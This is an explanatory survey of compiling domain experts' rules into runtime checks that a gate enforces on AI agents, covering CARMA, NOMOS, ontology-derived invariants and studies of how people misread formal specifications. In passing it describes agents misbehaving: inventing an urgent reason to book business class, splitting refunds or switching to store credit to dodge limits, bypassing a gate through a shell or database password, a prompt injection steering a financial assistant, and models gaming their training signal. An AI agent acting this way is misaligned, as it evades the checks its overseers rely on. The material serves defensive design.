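# Compiling Domain Experts' Invariants into Runtime Checks on AI Agents

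## What it means to compile an expert's rule into a check on an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools in a loop. A tool is a program function that a developer makes available to the model, for example to look up an order, issue a refund, or write a row to a database. On each turn, the model outputs a tool's name and arguments. Software around the model then runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next turn. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) call this software the "harness" in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, meaning everything outside the model that connects it to the world.

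Compiling a rule means turning it from a person's words into a check, which is a condition that a program can execute. The checks run in the gate, a program outside the agent that inspects each operation and can refuse it. An operation here is one tool call or database write that the agent has proposed but that has not yet taken effect.

Many important rules are invariants, conditions that must hold in every state the system reaches, whatever the agent does. One example is "No account has a negative balance." This rule doesn't mention the agent, its instructions or its reasons, so an accountant can state it without knowing anything about language models, and a program can test it by reading the balances. The specification is the versioned document that contains the invariants, the other rules and a description of what an attacker might try.

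### A rule in the prompt and a rule in the gate

An agent's rules usually go in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the text the model reads. A rule there only makes some outputs more likely than others. A user's insistence can outweigh it, and so can prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. If the agent makes a call that breaks the rule, the tool still runs it. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested an agent with an airline's policy in its prompt and no gate to block calls. On the stricter reading of the policy's confirmation clause, the agent broke the policy in 234 of 353 calls that changed data.

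With a gate, the model no longer decides whether a tool call runs. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) contains about the simplest working version. It uses the airline part of τ²-bench, a public test environment in which an agent handles bookings for simulated customers. Every tool call there already passes through a single method, so the gate replaces that method. Before any call that writes data, the new method checks 16 rules against the call and the current database. It uses no other information, so nothing the agent says to justify the call affects the outcome. If a rule forbids the call, the agent receives an ordinary tool error instead of a result, and it can then try something else or refuse the customer's request.

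The agent cannot skip such a rule as long as every operation passes through the gate, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. Ng and colleagues list it among the design principles for a harness. An agent that also has a command line on the same machine, or its own password to the database, can bypass the gate.

They also argue that failures are easier to catch and fix with rules than with training, because a broken rule produces an observable violation that engineers can fix within hours, while a model that has learned to game its training signal fails silently. This seems only partly right, because the gate records the operations it refuses, but when no rule covers an operation, the gate lets it through and logs no violation.

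A monitor can't check some rules by looking only at the current database. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of a refund. The agent looks up order 4821, checks the return policy, and then calls the refund tool for an amount of 127. Although the call has the right form and the order exists, the monitor blocks it, because a refund requires the return status "received" and the lookup gave "not shipped". The agent then changes its plan and asks for confirmation of the return. To make this decision, the monitor has to keep a summary of the trace, which is the recorded sequence of operations and results so far. The summary includes which facts the agent has established, where each came from, and which obligations are still open.

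According to Barke and Murali, much of the checking has to happen while the agent runs because its "program" is spread over prompts, tools, memories and orchestration code, some of which the agent may rewrite as it goes. Engineers therefore have no single body of source code to inspect beforehand. Barke and Murali also want engineers to analyse prompts and tool descriptions before deployment. For example, a static checker could flag a refund tool that becomes reachable before any step has confirmed the return, without running the agent.

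The parts of this design are old. For decades, relational databases have let a designer declare that every order must point to an existing customer, and have rejected any order that doesn't, whichever program sent it. In the 1980s, Bertrand Meyer's design by contract applied the same idea to program code. It gives each routine a condition that must hold before it runs and another that must hold after, and gives each class of objects an invariant. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorized ones. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely. An operating system of the day with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions was too large.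 Anderson was concerned with a malicious user who already has legitimate access and can run his own programs, and a hijacked agent with tools is in a similar position. Runtime verification is the study of monitors that compare a program's observed execution with a formal property, and Barke and Murali place their own monitor in that tradition.

### Kumar and Jha's proposal

In *The Missing Layer* (26 July 2026), Kumar and Jha call the goal "specification-to-execution". A domain expert writes an invariant, it compiles to a runtime check, and the check rejects any agent operation that would violate the invariant.

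Kumar and Jha argue that interpretability researchers, security engineers and evaluators all produce useful work, but every team that fields an agent builds its own log format, policy language and escalation path, and the pieces do not work together. They sort the work into five layers (legibility, specification, mediation, evaluation and escalation) and find the gap in specification, where people turn what they want into something a machine can check. In current deployments, they write, this layer typically consists of system prompts that individual engineers modify ad hoc, without the version control, review and sign-off that are the minimum for a production database schema.

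Two of the six design principles that Kumar and Jha propose concern how a specification becomes an executable check. One is elicitability, which requires that people who understand the domain can write the specification themselves, without training in formal logic. Kumar and Jha point to SQL, the standard database query language, and regular expressions as formalisms that succeeded because practitioners could write them. In their test case, a data engineer should be able to state a correctness rule for a warehouse table without first becoming a specialist in TLA+, a mathematical language for describing how systems behave.

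Adversary-awareness requires the author to write each rule on the assumption that the agent or an outsider will try to break it. The specification must therefore include a threat model, which lists what the adversary can do and what it cannot touch, and the runtime must uphold the rule under that model. Kumar and Jha consider a rule that holds only while the agent cooperates to be a description of intended behaviour, not a constraint.

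These two demands are harder to meet together than the paper suggests. A data engineer knows what a correct customer table looks like, but anticipating every way a hostile program might produce an incorrect one is a different skill, and the people who have it usually do not know the data warehouse.

The other four principles are composability (specifications from independent teams combine without contradicting or silently overriding each other), conformity (a concept such as "customer" means the same thing in every system), traceability (every decision can be traced to the specification that authorized or forbade it) and governability (changes happen under an explicit authority and process). Kumar and Jha don't claim that any of the six principles is new, only that nobody had assembled them as a target for AI oversight.

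Existing tools each meet part of that target. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, starts from text that anyone can read, but the rules end up in the model's weights, where nobody can audit them separately. Cedar, a language for stating who may access what in cloud systems, has formal semantics and version control but deals mainly with access rights. Specialists can express far richer conditions in TLA+ and proof assistants such as Lean, but for narrow subsystems.

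### The running example: a customer table that keeps history

The first worked specification in *The Missing Layer* concerns an agent that loads data into a warehouse, a database that a company keeps for analysis. One of its tables describes customers. When a customer moves house, the loader must not overwrite the old address, because last year's sales belong to last year's address. It closes the old row and adds a new one. Data engineers call this a slowly changing dimension of Type 2, a term from Ralph Kimball's school of warehouse design. For a customer who moved from Leeds to York in June 2025, the table might look like this:

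| customer key | city | effective_from | effective_to | is_current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-1042 | Leeds | 2023-03-01 | 2025-06-15 | false |
| C-1042 | York | 2025-06-15 | 9999-12-31 | true |

Each version runs from its start date up to, but not including, its end date. The far-off date in the second row means "until further notice".

Kumar and Jha state three invariants for the table:

- **One current row per customer.** For every customer key, the number of rows whose is_current value is true equals exactly 1. A write that set the Leeds row back to true would raise the count for C-1042 to 2.
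- **Valid, non-overlapping intervals.** In every row effective_from comes before effective_to, and no two versions of the same customer overlap. Moving the start of the York row back to 1 May 2025 would break this, since the customer would live in both cities for six weeks.
- **No gaps.** The history of each customer is continuous. Moving the start of the York row forward to 1 July 2025 would leave the customer with no address for the second half of June.

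The specification names the overlap test and the continuity test but does not define them. The natural reading is that, for the versions of one customer in date order r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, the two tests together require effective_to(rᵢ) = effective_from(rᵢ₊₁) for every i from 1 to n − 1. A program can evaluate this condition exactly.

Kumar and Jha's threat model assumes that the adversary, by which they mean the agent itself, may issue arbitrary write operations to the customer table. The gate therefore doesn't need to determine whether the agent is confused, hijacked or running a buggy script, because all three produce writes and the gate tests the writes. Kumar and Jha guarantee that the runtime rejects any write that violates the invariants. That guarantee is strong, but it covers only three conditions, which leave out some of what an engineer would want. An agent that changed "Leeds" to "Paris"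 in the closed row would falsify the history and still satisfy all three. Preventing that change requires a transition rule, which is a condition on the change from one state to the next.

Kumar and Jha make the same promise for rules that are much harder to check. In their motivating incident, an assistant at a financial firm had permission only to draft emails, but an instruction injected into news content could steer it. They write that the missing rule was that material from the news source may inform a summary but may not produce text that recommends an action to the user. They call this a two-line invariant that compiles to a runtime check. The rule may take only two lines to write, but checking it requires deciding whether a paragraph recommends an action. Unlike counting current rows, which is an exact predicate (a yes-or-no question that a program settles by computation), this is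 a semantic predicate, and a fallible judge, probably another language model, has to answer it.

### From the expert's text to the refused write

In the reference architecture, domain experts first write the specification, which includes the threat model, using worked examples, scenarios and template libraries. A compiler then checks the specification for type errors, conflicting policies and clauses that can never apply. It produces both instructions for a policy evaluator and monitors that check the invariants.

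Both run in the gate, a separate process beside the agent that all its tool calls must go through. Kumar and Jha call this process a sidecar. It contains a capability check (whether the agent holds the right to this kind of action), a policy evaluator (whether the action meets the conditions attached to that right) and an invariant monitor (whether the action would leave the system in a state that breaks an invariant). Their travel-booking example uses all three. The agent holds the right to charge a payment. A charge above the user's threshold needs the user's confirmation within 60 seconds. The sum of all charges in the session must stay within the user's budget, which the gate can't determine from a single charge.

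Suppose the warehouse agent proposes to move the start of the York row to 1 July. The capability check passes because the agent may write to the customer table. The policy evaluator also allows the write, because the customer specification sets no further conditions on writing. The invariant monitor detects that the resulting table would have a 16-day gap in the history of C-1042, and the sidecar rejects the write.

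It then logs the refusal with the version of the specification that was in force. Under the traceability principle, the record also identifies the clause and the authority responsible for it. The specifications are kept in a version-controlled repository with rules for who may approve a change. In the clinical example in *The Missing Layer*, an agent suggests medication doses. A safety committee is the responsible authority, the medical director and the information-security lead must sign off, and the audit record is kept for seven years.

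Kumar and Jha give a short proof that this arrangement makes incidents attributable. A team can look up the version number in the log record, then use it to look up the text and the responsible authority. They concede that the result follows immediately from the definitions. It is useful when a bad write gets through, because the team can find the version that allowed it and revise the clause. Kumar and Jha expect adversarial pressure and specification errors to keep causing such failures.

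### CARMA, the prototype

Kumar and Jha are building such a system, CARMA, for agents that ingest source data, design warehouses and write the pipelines that load them. Its compiler is meant to produce a runtime monitor and, for the most safety-critical properties, a TLA+ model as well. They chose this domain because warehouse engineers have spent decades working out what a correct table looks like, so the task is largely to transcribe existing knowledge. Success there would be weaker evidence that the approach works in domains where experts have never agreed on the rules.

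The reported status, principle by principle, is as follows.

| Principle | Component of CARMA | Reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitability | Specification language in Kimball's vocabulary | Implemented |
| Composability | Detection of conflicts between specifications | In progress |
| Conformity | Shared registry of concepts | Partial, one domain only |
| Adversary-awareness | Threat-model block and sidecar mediation | In progress |
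| Traceability | Audit log joined to specification version | Implemented |
| Governability | Versioned repository with approval workflow | Implemented |

"Implemented" means that the builders say the component exists, but it has not been independently validated. "In progress" means that the design is complete but the code is not. Kumar and Jha mark no entry as empirically validated, and they describe the whole account as design intent and current progress, without measured results. The adversary-awareness row matters most for specification-to-execution because it contains the sidecar, which would refuse the agent's write. By their account, a data engineer can already write the customer rules in CARMA's language, but the sidecar is still unfinished.

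*The Missing Layer* forecasts an open-source version 1.0 with reproducible results within twelve months of publication, so by about July 2027. A follow-up paper is to report how the runtime performs against an adversarial test suite and how it compares with existing data-quality tools and policy engines. On 3 August 2026, eight days after publication, the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, linked to no model, dataset or demonstration. This is weak evidence about whether the release will happen, since the code could appear elsewhere and the deadline is still months away.

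## Getting correct invariants from domain experts

The three rules for the customer table are exact enough for a program to evaluate, but people rarely state rules that exactly. The head of a customer service team is more likely to say "refunds need approval." A program can't check that rule as stated because it doesn't specify which payments count as refunds, when the approval has to exist, which refunds are exempt, or who may approve one.

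### Making "refunds need approval" checkable

The agent may have separate tools for returning money to a customer as a card refund, as store credit or as a cancelled charge. If the rule covers only card refunds, an agent that can't get approval can issue store credit instead. The team head also has to decide whether the rule applies to each payment or to the whole order. With a limit of $100 per payment, an agent could return $450 in five payments of $90.

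Timing is easy to overlook. Approval presumably has to come before payment, but how long does it last, and does it still count if the amount changes afterwards? In the customer table, the loader records a move in two writes, and the customer has no current row between them. A gate that tested "exactly one current row" after every write would block an ordinary change of address, so the rule has to hold at the end of the whole update.

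*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives a harder case from Arizona's Medicaid programme, which limits how many drug tests it pays for according to how long a patient has been abstinent. A patient more than 90 days past his last positive test may have three definitive tests (expensive tests that identify the specific drug) in 90 days. He has a negative definitive test on 23 March. On 26 March a cheaper screening test detects opioids, and the clinic orders a second definitive test the same day. But the screening result has moved him to the lowest tier, which allows one definitive test every seven days, and his last was three days earlier, so the programme won't pay. A billing agent that still had his old tier on file would approve the test. The rule's author has to specify which record the check reads and how recent that record must be.

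Exceptions need the same care. Suppose the team head wants immediate refunds for customers who were charged twice. The gate must then check the payment log for a double charge, because an agent under pressure from a customer may simply claim one occurred.

If the agent can write to the table of approvals, it can approve its own refunds. The team head must also decide whether anyone can override the rule. In Sterling's threat model, a human in the loop can commit a change that violates an invariant, so an expert who wants a rule that no one can override has to ask for it.

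With these answers, the rule might become the following. Let paid(o) be everything the company has already returned on order o, by any route. The gate allows a refund r on order o if at least one of these conditions holds:

- paid(o) + amount(r) ≤ $100;
- within the past 24 hours, a manager other than the person who requested the refund approved a total of at least paid(o) + amount(r) for order o;
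- r reverses a duplicate charge that appears in the payment log and that nobody has reversed yet.

Every term is now a number, a time or an identity that the gate can look up. A programmer could have guessed the $100 and the 24 hours, but only the company can say whether those guesses are right.

### Ways of writing the rule down

Kumar and Jha have the expert write in the vocabulary of their own field. Their warehouse specification counts rows for each "natural key" and compares effective dates, terms that a data engineer already uses. The drawback is that familiar words can make a rule sound complete when it leaves a case undecided. An engineer who writes "exactly one current row per customer" may want no current row for a customer who has closed her account.

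NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, FRET, uses restricted English instead. A requirement has slots for its scope, condition, component, timing and response, with the word "shall" after the component. The refund rule might read, "Whenever refund_total > 100 the refund_service shall immediately satisfy manager_approved." FRET translates the sentence into a formula in temporal logic, which describes sequences of events, and explains its meaning in words and a diagram. Another NASA tool, Ogma, can turn such requirements into input for Copilot, which generates monitors in C, so the engineer doesn't have to write a formula.

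Someone still has to connect the name "manager_approved" in the sentence to the right table, the right order and a manager who isn't the requester. FRET comes from aerospace, where a component typically has a fixed set of signals, so a rule about every order in a growing database fits its format less easily.

Some evidence suggests that structured interfaces help people without training in logic. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested one, ASQ-IT, in which users describe the behaviour they want to find in a driving agent's record, and the software builds a temporal-logic query. Success rates exceeded the study's threshold on every question (p < 0.03), but some participants confused "behind" with "in front of", and some ignored the constraints on what could happen along the way. In a search, the user can look at the result and try again, but in a runtime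 check these mistakes would allow or refuse the wrong operations.

Property specification patterns are templates for common temporal requirements, such as "A never happens" or "A must come before B". A travel manual that Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use as their running example contains a rule of the second form: check the distance before booking. For a trip from x to y they write

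¬booked(x, y) W checked_distance(x, y),

where ¬ means "not" and W means "weak until" (the formula here merges their separate terms for trains and flights). The agent may not book the trip until it has checked the distance, and may never book it if the check never happens. The variables matter, because without them a check of Toronto–Chicago would also clear a booking for Toronto–Montreal.

The same template would require an approval before a refund on the same order, but it would also let one approval cover any number of later refunds. This is why the refund rule above compares totals. Choosing a suitable template therefore takes skill. At a September 2025 seminar, Shahar Maoz noted that there had been very little research on whether people can learn these patterns and use them effectively (Chechik, Kang and colleagues, *Specification Engineering*).

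Experts can also start from concrete examples. The team head might say that an $80 refund without approval is fine, but a second $80 refund on the same order that day is not. At the same seminar, Daniel Neider presented a way to use such examples. An engineer writes the parts of a temporal formula she is sure of and leaves the rest blank, and an algorithm fills the gaps so that the formula agrees with her examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. But many rules can agree with a few examples. The team head's two examples fit any limit from $80 to just under $160 per order, as well as a limit of one refund a day.

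### Deriving rules from an ontology

With all of these methods, the expert starts from a rule she already has in mind. Sterling instead has her describe the domain first, then derives the rules from her description. The description is an ontology, a structured account of what exists in the domain and how it is related. Sterling builds it on Basic Formal Ontology, a general set of categories that people have used for complex processes such as disease progression.

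1. The expert identifies the central thing in the domain, for example a patient or a software vulnerability. She lists the processes that happen to it and the policy rules about it.
2. A language model looks for features that affect the design. An important one is whether two agents, each seeing part of the data, could jointly break a limit. Sterling's example is a budget of $100,000 from which one agent wants to spend $45,000 and another $60,000.
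3. The model lists the data each process reads or writes, groups processes whose data largely overlap, and defines a role for each group. A role can see only the data its processes need.
4. The model turns every policy rule into at least one invariant. It does the same for every precondition of a process, such as "no disclosure before a patch."
5. A person can then follow the central thing through its life cycle and check, at every change of state, whether the invariants block every change that the domain should prohibit. If a forbidden change gets through, she adds the missing rule and repeats the derivation.
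6. The model sorts the invariants. A single agent can enforce a rule that concerns only its own data, while a central program enforces rules that cut across roles, such as the shared budget.
7. The model converts the result into code. The expert runs it and clarifies the ontology where the behaviour looks wrong.

The walk in step 5 is the most useful part for finding rules that nobody thought of. For the customer table, the engineer would follow a row from creation through its time as the current row to its closure. She would then have to consider what may happen to a closed row, which would lead her to the rule that closed rows never change. Kumar and Jha's specification lacks this transition rule.

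The walk only looks for changes that the rules should block, so it can miss rules that block too much. Sterling's nine rules for disclosing security vulnerabilities suggest why the expert should also look for changes that the rules should allow. One rule forbids publication until the patch is out and the embargo deadline has passed, unless the flaw is already public. Another allows publication without a patch once the deadline has passed. Read literally, the first rule forbids what the second allows, because it requires a patch even after the deadline. Sterling makes the embargo terms configurable, which may resolve the conflict in the code. A second walk, through the changes that the rules should allow, would expose the conflict in the text.

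Sterling reports using ontologies to derive agents in seven problem domains, but personally built the ontologies for the two main examples and doesn't compare the results with those of another expert or method. The method also requires the expert to learn Basic Formal Ontology, for which Sterling recommends a book. That is a lot to ask of a billing specialist, and it is in some tension with elicitability. The software will enforce an invariant even if it is badly specified, so the system's guarantee doesn't cover such errors.

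### How often people misread formal rules

Several studies suggest that when an engineer or a language model writes the formula, having the expert read it to confirm that it matches her intention is a weak safeguard.

The most detailed studies concern linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary true-or-false statements. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk and nobody in a fairly knowledgeable audience noticed. In a first survey round, 90 students on a university logic course wrote and answered each other's questions. The researchers selected the most revealing questions for three further rounds. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas, and judged whether a given sequence of events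 satisfied a formula. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

| Participants | Wrong answers, formula to English | Wrong answers, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

All 29 researchers had seen LTL before, and 22 worked at least partly in formal methods. They still got more than a quarter of the formulas wrong when they had to write them, as someone authoring a rule must.

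The most common error in writing formulas was to leave out "always". In English, "a refund over $100 has an approval" covers every refund. In LTL, a formula without "always" applies only to the first moment of the sequence, so a gate compiled from it would check only the first operation. Four of the researchers made a subtler mistake when asked to specify that the red light is on in exactly one state. They wrote formulas like "eventually red is on, and after that it is always off," which also allow the light to flash several times before it goes off for good.

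People also misunderstand "until". In LTL, "x until y" requires y to happen at some point, but half of the 2021 students and 9 of the 11 students in 2022 gave translations that allowed y never to happen. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes another ambiguity, which is whether x must stop being true when y begins. LTL doesn't require this, though an ordinary English reader might expect it.

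Standard LTL describes infinite sequences, but agents' sessions end. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues extended the surveys to a version of LTL for finite sequences and again found mistakes, even among experts.

These surveys are limited because the students all came from one course at one university, and participants had no tool to test what their formulas meant. Greenman and colleagues point out that such a tool wouldn't necessarily help if the system and the formula contained the same mistake.

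Other logics don't seem much easier. In *Right or Wrong* (2024), novices did best with formulas about relations between objects, but only 37.05% of those submissions were correct. The rate was lower for formulas with "for all" or temporal operators, where wrong submissions were often too permissive. The 37.05% figure covers submissions rather than people, so it may include attempts that a user later corrected.

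Judging a finished specification is hard too. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, whether a set of temporal constraints would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a simple capture-the-flag game. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Participants tended to call specifications valid, so they were more accurate on valid specifications than on invalid ones. This bias is especially harmful in a sign-off procedure, which is meant to catch invalid specifications.

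People also misjudge invariants written in ordinary program code. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions with machine-written assertions, conditions that should hold for every correct result. Incorrect assertions were ones that rejected at least one valid result, like a gate rule that blocks legitimate work. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time but incorrect ones only 49% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Plain-English comments gave no overall benefit. Low-quality comments lowered accuracy compared with good ones, and raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 compared with no comment. An expert who relies on a generated summary of her rule may therefore become more confident without becoming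 more accurate.

In an experiment with 181 participants that Maoz described at the seminar, removing negations from formulas and using fewer operators were among the changes that most improved comprehension. Experts should therefore make fewer mistakes when reviewing "allow if the total is at most $100 or a manager approved" than "refuse unless it is not the case that the total exceeds $100 without approval."

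None of these studies had domain experts write rules for an AI agent, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how well such experts would do. A nurse or an accountant would know the subject better than a student knows a panel of coloured lights, but would usually know less logic than the student.

### What showing examples can catch

Software could show the expert a list of operations instead of a formula, and mark whether her draft rules would allow or refuse each one. How much this helps depends on what went wrong.

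Showing the team head a list of cases with the draft rule's verdicts works best when she has stated the rule wrongly. If the draft sets a limit of $100 per payment, the list could include two $90 refunds on one order, both allowed. She can object to that without reading a formula. But the list has to include a case where the draft differs from what she intended, and an arbitrary sample may not include one.

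Sometimes the expert can't state the rule. A clinician may recognise an unsafe dose without being able to give a condition that covers every unsafe dose. The clinical specification in *The Missing Layer* instead requires every dosing recommendation to cite an approved pharmacology source. A gate can confirm that the citation exists, but a recommendation can cite a genuine source and still give the wrong dose. A clinician who saw such a case would know the rule was inadequate, but she would still need a better one. Her verdicts on individual doses could help her write one, but they wouldn't be a rule themselves.

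A rule that never occurred to the engineer is the hardest to recover this way. If the software builds its examples from the existing rules, it will vary the dates and current flags in the customer table and never edit the city in a closed row. To reveal the missing rule, it has to build examples from everything the agent's tools can do. Even then, the engineer must notice the bad edit among many harmless ones. Sterling's life-cycle walk suits this problem better because it takes her through the changes systematically, but it also depends on her recognising a bad one.

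All of this relies on the expert's judgement, and *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that nothing can fully replace it. Engineers can test code against a specification, but the only standard for the specification itself is what the user wants. Lahiri proposes two partial measures of a specification, both based on a set of tests that each pair an input with a correct output. A specification is sound on those tests if it accepts every pair, and its completeness is the share of deliberately altered, wrong outputs that it rejects. In a gate, an unsound rule blocks legitimate operations and an incomplete one lets bad operations through.

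These measures can expose errors that reviewers miss. One of Lahiri's examples is a specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which expert reviewers had rated "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade duplicates, so an empty result always passed, even when the lists had elements in common. Automated tests found the gap. But the user still has to decide which outputs are correct.

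TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs from a user's request, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. For example, it might ask whether the shared elements of [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should be [2,2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-generated code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, up from 40% without it.

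That is a large gain from a small study. The developers were judging code, not rules for an agent, and Lahiri acknowledges that current results concern self-contained functions, without the side effects and changing state of real systems. Still, the contrast with Kaufman and Murali's programmers suggests that people may be much better at judging whether a result is right than whether a condition is right, although no experiment here compared the two directly.

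At the seminar, Alcino Cunha described a large study in which students learning a specification language received different kinds of hints. Students sometimes seemed to struggle with counterexamples, cases that show a formula is wrong. Only precise error locations improved their immediate performance, and no hint affected what they retained. TiCoder's approach looks more promising for domain experts because its users only answer questions and leave the repair to software, whereas the students had to repair the formula themselves.

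People who write formulas themselves can benefit from examples too. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, in which an engineer writes a temporal formula, inspects examples of what it means and revises it. Its developers report finding it useful even with their background in logic, but this is their experience, not a controlled test.

In MENTOR, one language model translates a manual into formal rules while another writes test sequences and labels them as compliant or not. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the rules and the labels doesn't prove that the rules capture every requirement. If both models misunderstand the manual in the same way, the test will still pass, so someone who knows the company's policy should review at least the labels.

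### Domains with and without written rules

Kumar and Jha's example only partly supports their view that warehouse rules mostly need transcribing. The three invariants are standard practice, and a data engineer would recognise them at once. The warehouse literature supplied the vocabulary and the main rules, but the example leaves open what happens halfway through an update or after a customer leaves. Kumar and Jha report no trial with data engineers that would show how long it takes to answer these questions.

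Airlines, travel departments and health insurers also have written policies, but they wrote them for people. The manual in MENTOR allows business class only when there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is left. Anand and colleagues found that agents often invented an urgent reason and then tried to book business class. A human travel clerk might ask for an explanation and judge it, but a gate has to check a record, and the manual doesn't specify which record counts as evidence of urgency. At the seminar, Mauricio Castillo-Effen questioned the assumption that written requirements contain all the information needed to formalise them. In his preliminary study of search-and-rescue drone design, human designers relied on unwritten context and repeated reformulation to work out what a requirement meant.

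Other domains have hardly any written rules. Many smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often handle money, come without specifications. Yi Li's group infers candidate invariants from the contracts' past transactions. A company could do the same with its refund records and ask the head of customer service to accept or reject each candidate. But the records wouldn't show why a pattern holds. If no past refund exceeded $2,000, the reason could be company policy, or that no product costs more than that.

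Even a long history may not yield a usable rule for some judgements. Sterling automates much of the disclosure of a confirmed vulnerability, where the conditions concern patches, deadlines and identification numbers. In that design, a human expert still decides whether a reported flaw is a genuine vulnerability, because Sterling considers the answer hard to check.

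## Translating written rules into formal conditions

Once an expert has decided what a rule should mean, someone has to write it as a condition that a program can evaluate. Engineers used to do this by hand, but now a language model usually reads the policy document and produces program code, a logical formula or a row in a table of rules.

Software can check at once that the result parses, meaning that it follows the grammar of the target language. That reveals little about what the result means. A model that is told only that refunds of more than $100 need approval could write the refund rule in either of two ways:

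- amount(r) > 100 → approved(r)
- paid(o) + amount(r) > 100 → approved(r)

Both formulas parse, so the grammar doesn't show which one the company wants. Only the formula with paid(o), the running total of refunds on order o, blocks a second unapproved $90 refund on the same order.

### How often translations are correct

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that specification is the bottleneck in making agents safe. It cites as evidence a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language were semantically correct.

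That range comes from *Planetarium*, by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, which first appeared in July 2024. GPT-4o translated 24.8% of the problems correctly without extra training, and Gemma 2 27B translated 34.2% correctly after fine-tuning. Both models are now more than two years old.

The models had to translate descriptions of puzzles into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. A program called a planner then searches for actions that reach the goal. In one puzzle, three blocks stand in two towers, and the task is to turn each tower upside down. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable. But a solvable translation can still be wrong. For example, its goal might repeat the starting position, in which case the planner can solve it without taking any actions.

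To test whether each translation meant the same as the correct answer, Zuo and colleagues converted both into graphs of objects and facts. They added any facts that the goal implied, then checked whether renaming the objects could turn one graph into the other. Many of the errors this strict test found had little to do with understanding the puzzle. The models kept adding object types to puzzles that don't use them, and accuracy rose considerably when the scoring ignored this.

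Newer results are mixed. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini up to three attempts at each problem, with feedback from a parser, a planner and a critic (another call to the same model to compare the translation with the description). On Planetarium, 26.7% of the final translations were equivalent to the correct answer without a worked example in the prompt, and 41.7% with one. On three similar kinds of puzzle from another benchmark, AutoPlanBench, the figures were 84.2% without an example and 71.4% with one.

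The wording of the source text seems to explain much of this difference, because software generated AutoPlanBench's descriptions from the correct answers, using templates. Both benchmarks include a kind of puzzle about a robot carrying balls between rooms. When translations of these puzzles were made without a worked example, the automatic checks accepted none of those from Planetarium's descriptions but 84.2% of those from AutoPlanBench's. A company's policy manual is probably further from a formal language than either benchmark's descriptions.

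Rosa and colleagues report that the same general pattern persists with the stronger models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The automatic checks often accept a translation, but agreement with the correct answer varies more.

None of these studies tested rules for an agent. A planning problem describes a whole situation, while a rule for a gate is usually a single condition, so the percentages don't apply directly. Yu and colleagues report closer figures for AgentSpec, a language for writing rules that a program enforces on agents. Model-generated AgentSpec rules for agents that act in physical environments reached 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall, which means they were nearly always right when they flagged something but missed about three in ten of the cases they should have caught.

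### The NOMOS compiler

NOMOS, the compiler that Yu and colleagues built, leaves the language model much less to write. A NOMOS rule consists of an identifier, a type, the tools it guards, a predicate, and the policy sentence it came from. The type is either a prohibition, which blocks a call while the predicate is true, or a precondition, which blocks a call until the predicate becomes true.

Whether a rule is compiled as a precondition or a prohibition matters when information is missing. If the gate has no record of a customer's confirmation, a precondition that requires it blocks the call. A prohibition lets the call through when the gate has no record of the fact that would trigger it. The compiler therefore defaults to preconditions for rules about confirmation and authorization.

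A policy document goes through four passes:

1. **Parse.** Ordinary code splits the document into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. **Extract.** A language model proposes candidate rules for each clause. This is the only pass that calls a model.
3. **Resolve.** Ordinary code checks every candidate against the list of available tools, then repairs or rejects the defective ones.
4. **Materialize.** Ordinary code writes out the surviving rules, together with a report of every repair and rejection.

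In the extract pass, the model must complete the phrase "block when" by choosing from a fixed list of 34 predicates across three customer-service domains. Software then determines whether the result is a prohibition or a precondition. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules freely and some came out backwards, blocking the permitted case, an error that the fixed list eliminated. Because the model's answers vary from run to run, the compiler extracts five times and keeps a combination of type, predicate and tool only if most of the runs produced it.

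For example, the airline policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." The model selects the predicate `cabin_is_basic_economy` and attaches it to the tool that changes a reservation's flights. The resolve pass confirms that the predicate is on the list, that the tool exists, and that the tool takes a reservation number, which the predicate needs to look up the cabin. The result is a prohibition on using that tool for basic economy reservations.

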